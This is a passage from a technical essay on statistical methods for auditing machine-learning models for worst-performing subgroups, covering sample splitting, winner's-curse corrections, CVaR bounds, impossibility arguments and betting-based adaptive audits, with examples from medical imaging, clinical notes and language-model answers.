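The results also depend on the score used to rank subgroups. Those in the table come from a score that favours large subgroups with balanced classes. When Siegl and colleagues ranked subgroups by AUC alone, the top five on Adult averaged 27 members and had an AUC near zero, and none passed the test. About one member in each had a negative label, so a single badly ranked person could produce an AUC that low. With the weighted score, the top five that passed averaged about 6,500 members, but their AUC was only 0.06 below the overall figure. An auditor who wants a high lower bound should likewise search for subgroups that have both a high error rate and enough members.

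Siegl and colleagues also planted a bad subgroup of 54 people by reversing the model's scores for them. The weighted search ranked this subgroup at the top when using AUC but missed it when using either of two other performance measures.

Tools for images have an additional problem, because someone has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested two leading tools of the time, Domino and PlaneSpot. Both cluster image embeddings together with information about the model's errors. Fifteen computer science students looked at 60 sets of photographs, 20 from each tool and 20 drawn at random from the model's errors. The students wrote 180 descriptions, one for each set they saw, of the kind of image on which the model did badly.

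The researchers then collected images that matched each description and found at least 15 images for 136 of the descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on a general sample of the same type of object. By this standard, 73% of the descriptions from Domino were correct, compared with 49% from PlaneSpot and 35% from the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. The matching images came from the same test set that the tools had searched, which may have made the descriptions seem somewhat more accurate than they were.

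Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images in a set were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for the two tools overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a tool that looks for errors may select the worst examples of a type of image that the model generally handles well. Three students described each set, and all three agreed for only 25% of the sets from the two tools. In an audit, a lower bound for a cluster therefore doesn't apply to someone's description of the cluster, because the description defines another subgroup, which needs its own count on fresh data.

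Bissoto and colleagues followed the two-stage design in the chest X-ray study described in the first section. They used a simplified version of Domino to learn their 15 clusters from 22,263 images that were separate from the test images. They left the correct labels out of the clustering, so the method can sort new images before anyone has labelled them. Each cluster had between 223 and 4,354 test images. After a Bonferroni correction, accuracy in 11 of the 15 clusters differed significantly from accuracy on the remaining images, compared with 8 of 17 groups based on recorded attributes.

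In the worst cluster, the model was wrong 39% of the time, plus or minus 3 percentage points. That interval isn't corrected for picking the worst of 15 clusters, but the sample is large enough that a corrected lower bound would still be about 35%. The worst group based on recorded attributes, patients with oedema (excess fluid), had an error rate of only 20%.

This witness subgroup is less informative than it seems. The model labelled nearly every image in the cluster as showing an enlarged heart, including 98% of the normal ones. The overall results imply that about 40% of the model's positive labels are wrong, so almost any large cluster of positive predictions would have a similar error rate. The other two clusters with an accuracy below 0.80 also had unusually many positive predictions. The lowest accuracy among the remaining 12 clusters was 0.83, which is higher than in the oedema group.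 Because the clustering used the model's predictions, it could widen the range of accuracies without finding a new kind of patient.

The researchers found a more specific pattern in the second-worst cluster, where pacemakers appeared repeatedly in the images. They retrained the model to do better on that cluster, and its balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. But only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so the improvement could be due to chance.

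### Alternatives to splitting

An auditor can recover some of the lost data by repeating the procedure with the roles of the two halves swapped. The auditor then uses each half to choose a subgroup, tests that subgroup on the other half, and computes each bound with error probability δ/2. If a subgroup has 12 errors in 30 test cases, its bound falls from 25.0% to 22.7%, but the auditor has two chances to find a bad subgroup. Both bounds are valid at any sample size, and the higher one is a lower bound on the family's worst-case error.

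*Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that combines the evidence from all the splits. It is designed for models that predict a risk, such as the chance that a patient returns to hospital, and checks whether the true risk differs from the prediction by more than a tolerance in any subgroup. The same test works for error rates if the outcome is whether the model erred and the predicted risk is set to zero. With a tolerance of 10%, it then checks whether any subgroup has an error rate above 10%.

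In the version with a single split, the auditor trains several models on the search part to predict where errors exceed the tolerance. For each model, the auditor ranks the test cases from highest to lowest predicted excess. Going down the ranking, the auditor keeps a running total of the observed excesses, weighted by the predicted ones. If the model has found a bad subgroup, the total climbs at first and then levels off or falls. The test statistic is the highest value that any of the totals reaches. The auditor simulates errors at exactly the tolerated rate to find how high this value could be by chance.

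With one split, the probability of a false alarm is at most δ at any sample size. Feng and colleagues also prove that trying more models reduces power only slightly. They recommend using only as much data for the search as the models need to become reasonably accurate, and keeping the rest for the test.

The cross-fitted version divides the sample into several folds and ranks the cases in each fold using models trained on the other folds, so that every case is used in both the search and the test. The guarantee then holds only in large samples, and only if the learned models converge as the sample grows. In simulations and on two real models, one for hospital readmissions and one for toxic comments, this version consistently detected poor calibration more often than earlier tests did.

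A positive result concerns the worst-case error across all subgroups that the attributes can define, not the error of any particular subgroup, because each fold has its own learned ranking. To bound this worst-case error, an auditor could repeat the test at rising tolerances, each time with the full δ, until it no longer rejects. The highest rejected tolerance is a lower confidence bound, because it can be too high only if the test wrongly rejects the first tolerance that every subgroup meets.

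If the auditor has a fixed list, another option is to use the full sample but correct only for subgroups that could plausibly have come out worst. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, call this the zoom correction. It gives an interval for the true rate of the subgroup with the highest observed rate. The simplest version uses a function T(r), which is an upper limit on the probability that an observed rate differs from the true one by more than r. The lower end of the interval takes four steps:

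1. Calculate how far each of the K subgroups is below the highest observed rate.
2. Find the Bonferroni margin r, for which T(r) = δ/K.
3. If the subgroup with the largest gap is no more than 4r below the highest rate, stop and report the highest rate minus r.
4. Otherwise, remove that subgroup from the list, subtract T((gap − r)/3) from δ, and return to step 2 with the smaller list and what remains of δ.

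Suppose 200 subgroups have observed rates with a standard error of 1 percentage point each. The highest rate is 30%, nine others are between 25% and 30%, and the remaining 190 are at 10%. The Bonferroni margin is 3.7 points, so the procedure removes every subgroup more than 14.6 points below the highest. This removes all 190 subgroups at 10% and uses almost none of δ. The margin for the remaining ten is 2.8 points, which raises the lower bound from 26.3% to 27.2%.

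The zoom correction doesn't help with small subgroups. With 40 cases per subgroup and error rates around 10%, the Bonferroni margin is about 17 points, so a subgroup's error rate would have to be 69 points below the highest observed rate before the correction removed it. The auditor then gets a slightly lower bound than from a one-sided Bonferroni correction, because the zoom correction also uses part of δ for the upper end of its interval.

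The interval covers the error of the selected subgroup. Zrnic and Fithian prove that if the same T(r) applies to every subgroup, the interval also covers the highest true error in the list, so its upper end is an upper bound on that error. At the same confidence, the subgroup with the highest true error is among those whose observed rates are within 2r of the highest observed rate. In the example, all ten subgroups remain candidates. Subgroups differ in size in most audits, so a common T(r) has to be loose enough for the smallest. A variance-adaptive version allows different margins, but the proof for the highest true error assumes a common margin.

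Researchers who run clinical trials face the same problem when they look for patients whom a treatment harms. León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, correct the estimated effect in the selected subgroup by resampling. They start with a fixed list of candidate subgroups. For example, four cut points on each of two patient characteristics can define up to 136 subgroups. They reweight the patients at random many times, select a subgroup again each time, and record how much the reweighting raised that subgroup's estimate. The average increase measures how much selection inflates the estimate. They subtract it from the original estimate, along with a smaller correction for the subgroup they first selected.

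The resulting interval covers the effect in the selected subgroup, not the largest effect in the family, and it is valid only in large samples. León and Anderson stress that the selection must use the same statistic as the final report. If an auditor selected a subgroup by its average loss but reported its error rate, the correction would be for the wrong selection. The auditor would have to rank the candidates again by error rate before applying the correction.

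## Why no useful bound covers every possible subgroup

If any set of examples can count as a subgroup, then the examples the model gets wrong form a subgroup with an error rate of 100%. A useful upper bound on the worst subgroup's error therefore requires a restricted family of subgroups. A two-stage audit can give a valid lower bound without fixing that family in advance.

Requiring subgroups to have a minimum mass helps only a little. If a model errs on 10% of the population, half of its mistakes form a subgroup with a mass of 5% and an error rate of 100%. With a minimum mass of 20%, the worst subgroup contains all the mistakes and an equal number of correct cases, so its error rate is 50%. For any minimum mass m, the worst-case error rate is the overall error rate divided by m, or 1 if that is smaller. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) derives this formula for deterministic models.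 Once m is fixed, the worst case depends only on the overall error rate, so auditing all these subgroups would provide no information beyond that rate.

Defining subgroups by the model's inputs alone, as in "women over 70 with a side-view X-ray", doesn't help if the inputs are so detailed that no two cases are alike. The rule is meant to exclude subgroups such as "patients the model misdiagnosed", but a list of those patients' inputs would define the same subgroup.

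### Two worlds that give the same sample

Suppose the model's overall error rate is 10%, and consider two worlds in which that could be true.

- In the uniform world, the model has a 10% chance of error on every input, because patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Every subgroup has an error rate of 10%.
- In the scattered world, the model always fails on a tenth of the inputs and never on the others. The bad inputs lie so finely scattered among the good ones that they follow no recognisable pattern. Together they form a subgroup with an error rate of 100%.

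The scattered world divides the possible inputs into 10 billion equally likely cells, and one roll of a ten-sided die for each cell determines whether the model fails there. An auditor then draws 8,000 cases. These form about 32 million pairs, so the chance that any two cases share a cell is about 0.3%. If none do, each case has its own die roll, so the model errs on each independently with probability 10%, just as in the uniform world. Adding more cells makes the chance of a shared cell arbitrarily small, so no analysis of the sample can distinguish the two worlds.

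With m set to 5%, any method that gives a valid 95% upper bound on the worst-case error in every possible world has to report 100% in at least 95% of audits in the scattered world, whatever the outcome of the random draw. Because samples from the two worlds look the same, it also has to report 100% in about 95% of audits in the uniform world, where no subgroup has an error rate above 10%.

If m is larger than 10%, the worst case in the scattered world is 10% divided by m. So without further assumptions, an auditor can cap the worst case only at the overall error rate divided by m (or at 1). This cap always holds, because a subgroup cannot contain more mistakes than the whole population:

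m × e(G) ≤ (mass of G) × e(G) ≤ overall error rate

With 800 errors in 8,000 cases, the 95% upper bound on the overall error rate is 10.6%. That caps the error rate at 53% in every subgroup that makes up at least a fifth of the population. To guarantee an error rate of at most 20% in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of the population, the auditor would have to show that the overall error rate is at most 1%.

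Lower bounds remain valid in both the uniform and scattered worlds, but they cannot reveal the scattered subgroup. A lower bound that is valid in the uniform world is at most 10% in at least 95% of audits. The same is true in the scattered world, even though the worst-case error there is 100%. A search can succeed only if the bad inputs have something in common, so that a rule learned from some cases also applies to others.

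The argument fails when inputs repeat often enough. Suppose there were only a million possible inputs, all equally likely. The 8,000 cases would then include about 32 pairs with identical inputs. In the uniform world, the model is right on one member of a pair and wrong on the other 18% of the time, so the auditor would expect about six such pairs, compared with none in the scattered world.

*Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) finds a similar threshold for confidence intervals on the average outcome at given inputs. Intervals that are valid for every population can become arbitrarily narrow if the number of distinct inputs is far below n², but not if it is far above. Combinations of a few yes-or-no attributes repeat often, but some inputs, such as X-rays, practically never do. Barber's *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) finds that when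 inputs never repeat and outcomes are yes-or-no, the interval width has a lower limit that does not depend on the sample size.

### The theorem behind the two worlds

The two worlds are adapted from a proof in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020). Their theorem is about prediction intervals, such as a range for how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. They ask whether such intervals can be guaranteed to miss the true outcome at most a share α of the time in every subgroup with a mass of at least m, whatever the population.

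A trivial way to keep the miss rate at or below α in every subgroup with at least a fraction m of the population is to use intervals that miss at most αm of the time overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, its miss rate would be at most αm/m = α. For example, giving everyone a 99.5% interval allows at most 5% misses in every subgroup with at least a tenth of the population. If outcomes follow a bell curve around the prediction, those intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals. Protecting subgroups with 1% of the population would make them 78% wider than 95% intervals.

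Barber and colleagues prove that when inputs never repeat, no valid method is essentially better than this. The average width is at least

the minimum, over c from 0 to 1, of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × W(1 − cαm)

where W(p) is the smallest average width that someone who knew the population could achieve with coverage p. Setting c = 1 gives the trivial method. Smaller values of c describe a variant that gives most patients even wider intervals and a random few an empty one.

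The main step in the proof again uses subgroups made of mistakes. It replaces the population with a very long list of cases drawn from it. If the list is much longer than n², a sample of n cases from it will almost never contain the same case twice, so it looks like a sample from the population. But each input appears on the list only once, so a rule about inputs can pick out any set of cases, including those with the most extreme outcomes. A method valid for every population must also be valid for the list, so it has to cover most outcomes even among cases selected for their outcomes, which requires very wide intervals.

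Useful intervals become possible again if the family of subgroups is restricted. Barber and colleagues give a method that is valid for any family and any sample size. For each new patient, it computes the width needed in every sufficiently large subgroup that contains the patient and uses the greatest of these widths. The result depends on the family's complexity, as measured by its VC dimension:

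- If the VC dimension is well below mn/(ln n)², the intervals are nearly as narrow as if the same method had used the true population instead of a sample.
- If the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, the trivial limit generally returns. The proof uses a slightly stronger definition of validity, which also covers some kinds of dependent data.

Half-spaces reach the higher threshold when there are more than twice as many attributes as cases, as there would be for an auditor with 300 labelled X-rays, each represented by 1,000 numbers. Even for simple families, finding the greatest width may take too much computation.

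### The worst share of estimated risks

Another option is to assume that errors are not scattered arbitrarily across patients. If similar patients have similar risks, for example, the model's errors on some patients are informative about its errors on others. Li and colleagues make an assumption of this kind. In their method, the auditor chooses core attributes Z, such as age and race, and considers every subgroup that those attributes can define and that makes up at least a fraction m of the population.

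Let μ(Z) be the model's risk for people with attributes Z. This is the average loss, or the error rate if the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The worst subgroup contains the people with the highest risks, up to a share m of the population, and its average risk is

CVaR(m) = min over η of { η + E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)] / m }

The name stands for conditional value at risk, which investors use to measure the average loss in the worst share of outcomes. The minimum occurs when η is the risk at the cut-off between the worst share m and everyone else.

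Suppose the attributes divide the population like this:

| Share of population | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 3% | 40% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 12% | 15% |
| 80% | 5% |

The overall error rate is 8.25%. With m = 10%, the worst subgroup contains everyone in the top two rows and a sixth of the people in the third, so its error rate is (3 × 40% + 5 × 25% + 2 × 15%)/10 = 27.5%. The formula gives the same answer with η = 15%. Without the attributes, the auditor could conclude only that the worst subgroup's error rate is at most 82.5%.

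An auditor who cannot choose m can instead find the smallest subgroup size at which the worst-case error is tolerable. If the auditor tolerates an error of up to 30%, that size is 8.3% of the population.

### The two-stage estimator

An auditor never observes μ(Z), because each case shows only whether the model erred once. Li and colleagues therefore estimate it with a second model:

1. Divide the audit sample into K folds and set one aside.
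2. On the other folds, train the second model to predict the audited model's loss from Z. Estimate the cut-off that a share m of the predicted risks exceed.
3. On the fold set aside, compute CVaR(m) from the predicted risks.
4. Correct the result. For each case above the cut-off, subtract the predicted risk from the observed loss. Add up these differences, then divide by m and by the number of cases in the fold.
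5. Repeat with each fold set aside in turn, and average the results.

Suppose the fold has 4,000 cases and m is 10%, so 400 cases lie above the cut-off. Their average predicted risk is 27.5%, but the audited model errs on 96 of them, or 24%. The correction of −3.5 percentage points brings the estimate to 24%. When the cut-off selects exactly a share m, the predicted risks cancel out, and the estimate is the observed error rate among the held-out cases that the second model ranked as riskiest.

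The estimator is safer for lower bounds than for upper bounds. If the second model ranks people badly, the 10% it selects are not the true worst 10%, so their error rate is below the worst case. With 96 errors in 400 selected cases, the exact 95% lower bound is about 20.5%. That bound still holds for the selected people, who are a witness subgroup like any other found by search. But an upper bound from the same count doesn't limit the error rate among people whose risk the second model underestimated.

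### How errors in the second model enter the bound

Li and colleagues prove that in large samples, the estimate plus or minus the usual multiple of its standard error covers the true CVaR with the stated confidence. The proof requires the second model's largest error to shrink faster than n^(−1/3). It also requires risks to vary continuously around the cut-off, which excludes populations with only a few levels of risk, like the one in the table.

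They also give a bound for finite samples. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the estimate from one fold differs from the true CVaR by at most

(2/m) × [ √(excess error) + (misfit) + C × B × (2K ln(2/δ)/n)^(1/4) ]

The excess error is the second model's squared error on the held-out fold minus that of the best model of the same type, or zero if the difference is negative. The misfit is the typical distance between that best model's predictions and the true risks. B is the largest possible loss, and C is an unspecified constant.

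The factor 2/m multiplies every error. When m is 5%, the factor is 40, so a misfit of 1 percentage point adds 40 points to the bound. With 10,000 cases, two folds, δ = 0.05 and a maximum loss of 1, the last term alone is nearly 800%, even if C is only 1. The bound shows how errors grow as subgroups shrink, but it is far too loose to report in an audit of this size.

The misfit also depends on the true risks, which the auditor cannot observe. Suppose Z includes every input, and the second model predicts a 10% risk for everyone. Its average squared error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in both the uniform and the scattered world. In the uniform world its predictions are perfect, and the 0.09 is due to chance. In the scattered world the true risks are 0% and 100%, so a perfect second model would have a squared error of zero. An auditor who measures 0.09 cannot tell which world produced it. The guarantee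 therefore relies on the assumption that the second model can represent the true risks and learn them from the available data.

### Results on medical and satellite data

Li and colleagues tested models that predict warfarin doses on data from 4,788 patients, using all the patient features as core attributes. In the worst 5%, the average squared error was up to six times the overall average. Linear regression did about as well as more complex models, even in small subgroups. The published error bars show variation between 50 random runs, so the sixfold increase is an estimate, not a confidence bound.

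They also compared four models that classify land use in satellite images. On images from 2002 to 2013, all four were right 59% to 61% of the time. DenseNet IRM had the best average loss, while a model based on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with text, had the best estimated worst-case loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was right 56% of the time overall and 38% of the time in Africa. None of the others exceeded 53% overall or 33% in Africa. The model with the best worst-case estimate also did best on the later images, but a single comparison of four models is weak evidence, particularly since CLIP was already known for its robustness.

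### The same average over a list of groups

In *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) apply CVaR to a finite list of groups. They take the gap between each group's rate and the average rate, then average the gaps over the share m of groups where they are largest. This average is never greater than the largest single gap, so evidence that it exceeds some value is also evidence that at least one group's gap does.

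The relaxed version, which averages the largest gaps, can take fewer cases to test. With K equally common groups, deciding whether the single largest gap is zero or at least ε requires on the order of K/ε² cases. For the relaxed version, the number needed grows only with √K, because the test uses pairs of cases from the same group, and about √K cases are enough to produce some pairs. If the auditor can also choose which groups to sample, the number does not depend on K.

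However, the number of cases required rises steeply as the gap shrinks. Ignoring constants, the relaxed test needs 1/(ε⁴m²) cases when the auditor chooses the groups, which is a million for a gap of 10 percentage points in the worst tenth of the groups. Testing the largest gap among the 2,592 subgroups in the earlier European example would take about 260,000 cases. By this rough comparison, the relaxed test saves data only when there are more than 10,000 groups.

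### Errors that cancel out

An audit based on core attributes covers only the subgroups that those attributes can define, and it can completely miss errors in others. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) show this in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* with simulated answers, divided equally between two subgroups. Each answer had a stated confidence of either 35% or 65%. In one subgroup, answers were correct 10 percentage points more often than the stated confidence implied, and in the other, 10 points less often. These errors cancel at each confidence level, so answers with 65% confidence are correct 65% of the time overall.

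The table gives the share of 2,000 simulated audits that detected an error, using tests with a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. In the simulations for the final row, the subgroups differed from the stated confidence by 35 points.

| Difference from stated confidence | Cases | Confidence only | Subgroup only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 | 5.1% | 59.5% | 36.3% |
| 10 points | 500 | 4.6% | 99.8% | 97.4% |
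| 10 points | 2,000 | 5.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 35 points | 2,000 | 5.0% | 100% | 100% |

The audit based on confidence alone detected the problem at a rate no higher than its false alarm rate, however much data it had. The test worked correctly, because the average error at each confidence level was zero.

Dey and colleagues measured the difference between correctness and confidence, but error rates cancel in the same way. In the 35-point version, the error rates for answers with 65% confidence are 0% in one subgroup and 70% in the other. For answers with 35% confidence, they are 30% and 100%. If confidence is the only core attribute, the CVaR of the worst quarter is 65%. Adding subgroup as a second core attribute raises it to 100%.

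Adding attributes can also reduce power. With 100 cases and a 10-point difference, the audit that used both subgroup and confidence detected the problem less often than the one that used only subgroup. The best choice of attributes depends on the error. When Dey and colleagues distorted the confidence scores but left the subgroups alike, the confidence-only audit detected the distortion in 68% of runs with 500 cases, the audit with both variables in 56%, and the subgroup-only audit in 5%, which is its false alarm rate.

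The relevant attribute may be one that nobody would think to list. In real answers from the language model Qwen, Dey and colleagues found a group of 510 test answers with an average confidence of 92%, of which only 1% were correct. The group consisted of answers longer than 1,018 tokens (pieces of words). Of the 510 answers, 498 had reached the 1,024-token limit, and the 20 long answers the researchers inspected had all stopped before giving a final result. An audit by subject or user demographics could easily have missed this group.

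Sometimes the available records determine which subgroups can be compared. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* could compare only groups defined by which signals were present, because its dataset does not identify manufacturers, hospitals or patients.

### Who should choose the family, and when

An auditor can use statistics to determine which families of subgroups are small enough to audit with the available data, but not to decide whom the audit should protect. Barber and colleagues suggest that patients care about accuracy among people like themselves, not among arbitrary collections of dissimilar people, but they leave open which families are most meaningful. Monteiro Paes and colleagues let the auditor set each group's weight, for example to give small groups more influence as a matter of policy.

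The developer should not make this choice alone, because leaving out an attribute can hide a failure. deVadoss simulated a similar conflict of interest, in which the company deploying a model declares the mix of uses it will be evaluated on. Without a penalty for misreporting, skewing the declared mix raised the probability of certification from 2.3% to 48%. In the 421 of 500 simulated worlds where the true failure rate exceeded the tolerance, the probability of an unsupported certificate rose from 0.2% to 45.7%.

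A regulator or independent auditor is better placed to settle the list of subgroups, after asking clinicians, affected groups and the developer where the model might fail. Accepting many suggestions loosens the bounds relatively little, because the Bonferroni correction grows only slowly with the length of the list.

Fixing the family of subgroups before seeing any test errors protects certificates as well as flags. Someone who chooses the family afterwards can drop the subgroups on which the model did badly. The remaining upper bounds are still valid if the auditor corrects for the original list, but the certificate no longer covers the people who most need it.

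An auditor can choose the family of subgroups using complaints, incident reports, the developer's own tests or a separate search sample, but not the test cases. If the auditor publishes the attributes, the minimum mass and the code that assigns cases to subgroups before anyone compares the model's predictions with the labels, others can check that the family did not change.

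## Audits that choose their cases as they go

The bounds so far assume that the auditor fixed the sample before counting any errors. In audits of generative AI, someone has to judge each answer by hand, so the auditor often checks a few answers, picks the next cases where the system looks weak, and stops when the conclusion seems clear. Developers often build test suites of only 10 to 50 cases this way, according to Zhou and colleagues. Ordinary confidence bounds are not valid for such audits, but auditors can use bounds designed for them.

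### Why early looks invalidate a fixed-sample bound

Suppose a subgroup has a true error rate of 10%. An auditor decides beforehand to check 40 cases and to flag the subgroup if the exact 95% lower bound is above 10%. This raises a false flag 4.2% of the time. If the auditor instead recomputes the bound after every case and stops as soon as it exceeds 10%, the chance of a false flag within 40 cases is 12%. Two errors in the first three cases would be enough to raise one. With no limit on the number of cases, the chance approaches 100%, because random variation eventually pushes the bound above the true rate.

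Statisticians have warned since the 1940s against checking whether results are significant before deciding whether to collect more data, but the practice remains common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to doing this.

When an auditor also chooses the cases, dropping subgroups that look fine and testing more of those that look bad brings back the winner's curse. There is no fixed list of subgroups to correct for, because nobody can say how many others the auditor would have tried if the results had been different.

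### Testing by betting

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that stays valid however the auditor chooses cases and whenever the auditor stops. Ramdas and colleagues explain it as a betting game. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against a hypothesis, such as "the model is at least 90% accurate". Before each case, the auditor sets one factor that will multiply the wealth if the model errs and another that will multiply it if the model is right. The bet must be fair, meaning the expected factor is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true.

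Under a true hypothesis, the auditor's wealth is therefore not expected to grow, and no rule for choosing cases or stopping can change that. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of a lucky streak:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ

To see why, let δ be 0.05 and suppose the auditor stops when the wealth reaches 20. The expected final wealth is at most 1. It is also at least 20 times the probability of reaching 20, since wealth is never negative. That probability is therefore at most 1/20.

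The simplest bet that Zhou and colleagues use is a likelihood ratio. The auditor picks an alternative accuracy below the target and divides the probability of each result under the alternative by its probability under the target. With a target of 90% and an alternative of 60%, the factors are

- 0.4/0.1 = 4 for an error
- 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 for a correct answer

If the true accuracy is exactly 90%, the expected factor is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, and at any higher accuracy it is less than 1. After 4 errors in 10 cases, the wealth is 4⁴ × (2/3)⁶, or about 22. Because this is above 20, the auditor can reject the hypothesis that the accuracy is at least 90% with 95% confidence.

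The auditor could have drawn those 10 cases from 10 different subgroups. Under the hypothesis, every subgroup meets the target, so every bet was fair, and the result needs no correction for the number of subgroups considered. The earlier cases guide the search and the next one provides the test, as if the auditor split the sample anew at every case. The auditor must choose the subgroup and the bet before seeing each case's result, and must draw the case at random from the chosen subgroup.

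The choice of alternative affects the power of the test but not its validity. If the auditor finds a subgroup with 60% accuracy, the wealth reaches 20 after about ten cases. In a subgroup with accuracy above 77%, the same bet loses wealth in the long run. The audit would therefore probably miss a subgroup with 80% accuracy, even though that is well below the 90% target.

### From repeated tests to a lower bound

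Zhou and colleagues test a single target and do not estimate the worst-case error. As with the test of Feng and colleagues, an auditor can still get a lower bound by repeating the test on the same cases with different targets, each time with the full δ. Let t be the error rate that a target tolerates, and keep the alternative at 40% errors. After k errors in n cases, the wealth from betting against t is

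W(t) = (0.4/t)^k × (0.6/(1 − t))^(n − k)

For 4 errors in 10 cases, W is about 260 at t = 5%, 22 at t = 10% and 6 at t = 15%. W equals 20 at t of about 10.4%, so the 95% lower bound on the worst-case subgroup error is about 10.4%.

No subgroup's error exceeds the true worst case, so the bet against that value is fair at every step. The bound is therefore too high with probability at most 5%.

*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) applies the same construction to an average. It defines a confidence sequence as a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value at once with the stated probability. Since the guarantee covers every sample size, an auditor can report the highest lower bound reached at any point in the audit.

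Choosing cases along the way gives a weaker bound. If the auditor had named one subgroup and fixed the 10 cases in advance, the exact lower bound would have been 15.0% instead of 10.4%. If the auditor moved between subgroups, the betting bound also shows only that at least one subgroup has an error rate of 10.4% or more, not which one. To identify one, the auditor could draw new cases from the most suspect subgroup and compute an ordinary exact bound.

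### The model's hypothesis and the auditor's

Zhou and colleagues set up two opposing hypotheses:

- The model's hypothesis is the null hypothesis from the first section, that every subgroup above a minimum mass meets the target.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that, within a budget of B cases, the auditor's strategy will settle on failing subgroups and pick only those from then on.

Rejecting the auditor's hypothesis means the model passes this particular audit. The two hypotheses cannot both be true, because a strategy can't settle on failing subgroups if there are none. So the auditor can run both tests at the full level δ, and the chance of any false rejection is still at most δ.

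Starting the second test before case B is not useful, because a strategy that has found nothing after B − 1 cases could still find a failing subgroup on case B. Until then, its results look the same as those of a strategy that will never find one. Zhou and colleagues prove that before case B, even if the auditor's hypothesis is false, no valid test can reject it more often than the test's permitted false alarm rate.

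From case B, the auditor places a second series of bets in which correct answers raise the wealth. With a target of 90% and an alternative of 95%, each correct answer multiplies the wealth by about 1.06 and each error halves it. Reaching 20 takes at least 56 correct answers, so with a budget of B = 40 cases, the earliest the model could pass is at the 95th case.

A pass shows only that, from case B onwards, the strategy picked at least one subgroup that met the target. It is evidence about all subgroups if the strategy is asymptotically consistent, meaning that its choices converge on failing subgroups whenever one above the minimum mass exists. Zhou and colleagues prove that for such a strategy, the two hypotheses become opposites as the budget grows without limit, so in that limit passing the audit means every subgroup meets the target.

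Many strategies satisfy this condition, including random sampling with a suitable model that learns to predict errors. But the condition only describes what happens as the number of cases grows without limit, so satisfying it doesn't guarantee good results from 40 cases. In the scattered world of the previous section, where the audited model fails on a random tenth of 10 billion kinds of input, even a consistent strategy might need billions of cases to find the pattern.

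### Tests on science questions and clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice science questions. They simulated whether a model answered each question correctly, so they knew its true accuracy on every type of question. The target accuracy was 85%. In the failing models, accuracy on chemistry questions was 25–40%, 50–75% or 60–77%, depending on the question's level and the severity of the failure. Accuracy on biology and physics questions was at least 85%.

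The adaptive auditor did not know the subject of any question. After each answer, it retrained a group of small neural networks to predict accuracy from the text, then picked its next question from the 5% with the lowest predicted accuracy. If those predictions were not below the target, it explored more widely. Each audit could use up to 250 questions, and the researchers ran 100 audits per setting.

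The adaptive auditor detected failing models far more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan, who often passed those models. If an auditor knew where the failure was, as few as 15 to 25 questions were enough. No method reported a failing subgroup when the model had none.

Power also depended on how the auditor bet. A fixed bet loses wealth while the auditor is still searching. In the earlier example, ten correct answers at the start would reduce the wealth to 0.017, and the auditor would then need six errors in a row to reach 20, instead of three from a fresh start. Zhou and colleagues reduce this loss by dividing the initial wealth into portions that start betting at different times. They also adjust the alternative accuracy as results come in, using only past cases. Using both changes together gave the highest power.

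The second test used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from clinical notes. Experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 items to compare. The system agreed with the experts on 88% of items overall, but on only 58% in the worst category. Agreement was below the 83% target in 11 of the 28 categories.

The adaptive auditor concentrated on the inaccurate categories without being told which they were. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84. The combined method again had the highest power, and only an auditor who already knew which categories were inaccurate needed fewer items. All the items came from the same 81 notes, so the experiment is better evidence of how well the auditor searches this collection than of how the system would do on other patients' notes.

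Auditors of generative AI often have no existing collection of test cases and must write them or generate them with another model. The guarantee then applies to the population of generated cases. A failing subgroup that makes up 5% of that population might be much rarer in real use, and the generator might never produce some common kinds of request.

### Flagging groups from incident reports

Sometimes the cases arrive as complaints, so the auditor doesn't choose them. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, use betting to monitor such reports for groups that suffer disproportionate harm. They test whether a group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of the population. They cannot calculate an error rate, because people who had no problem rarely file a report.

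If a group makes up 10% of the population and β is 2, the hypothesis is that the group files at most 20% of the reports. One fair bet multiplies the wealth by 1.8 when someone in the group files a report and by 0.8 when anyone else does, since 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. Dai and colleagues adjust the size of the bet after each report and keep a separate wealth for every group. They apply a Bonferroni correction by flagging a group when its wealth reaches K/δ, where K is the number of groups.

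The correction requires relatively few extra reports because the wealth of an over-represented group grows exponentially, while the threshold is only proportional to the number of groups. If the group in the example files 40% of the reports, its wealth grows by about 11% per report. With δ = 0.1, flagging it takes about 23 reports if it is the only group and about 56 if it is one of 29. Having 100 times as many groups would add about 46 more reports.

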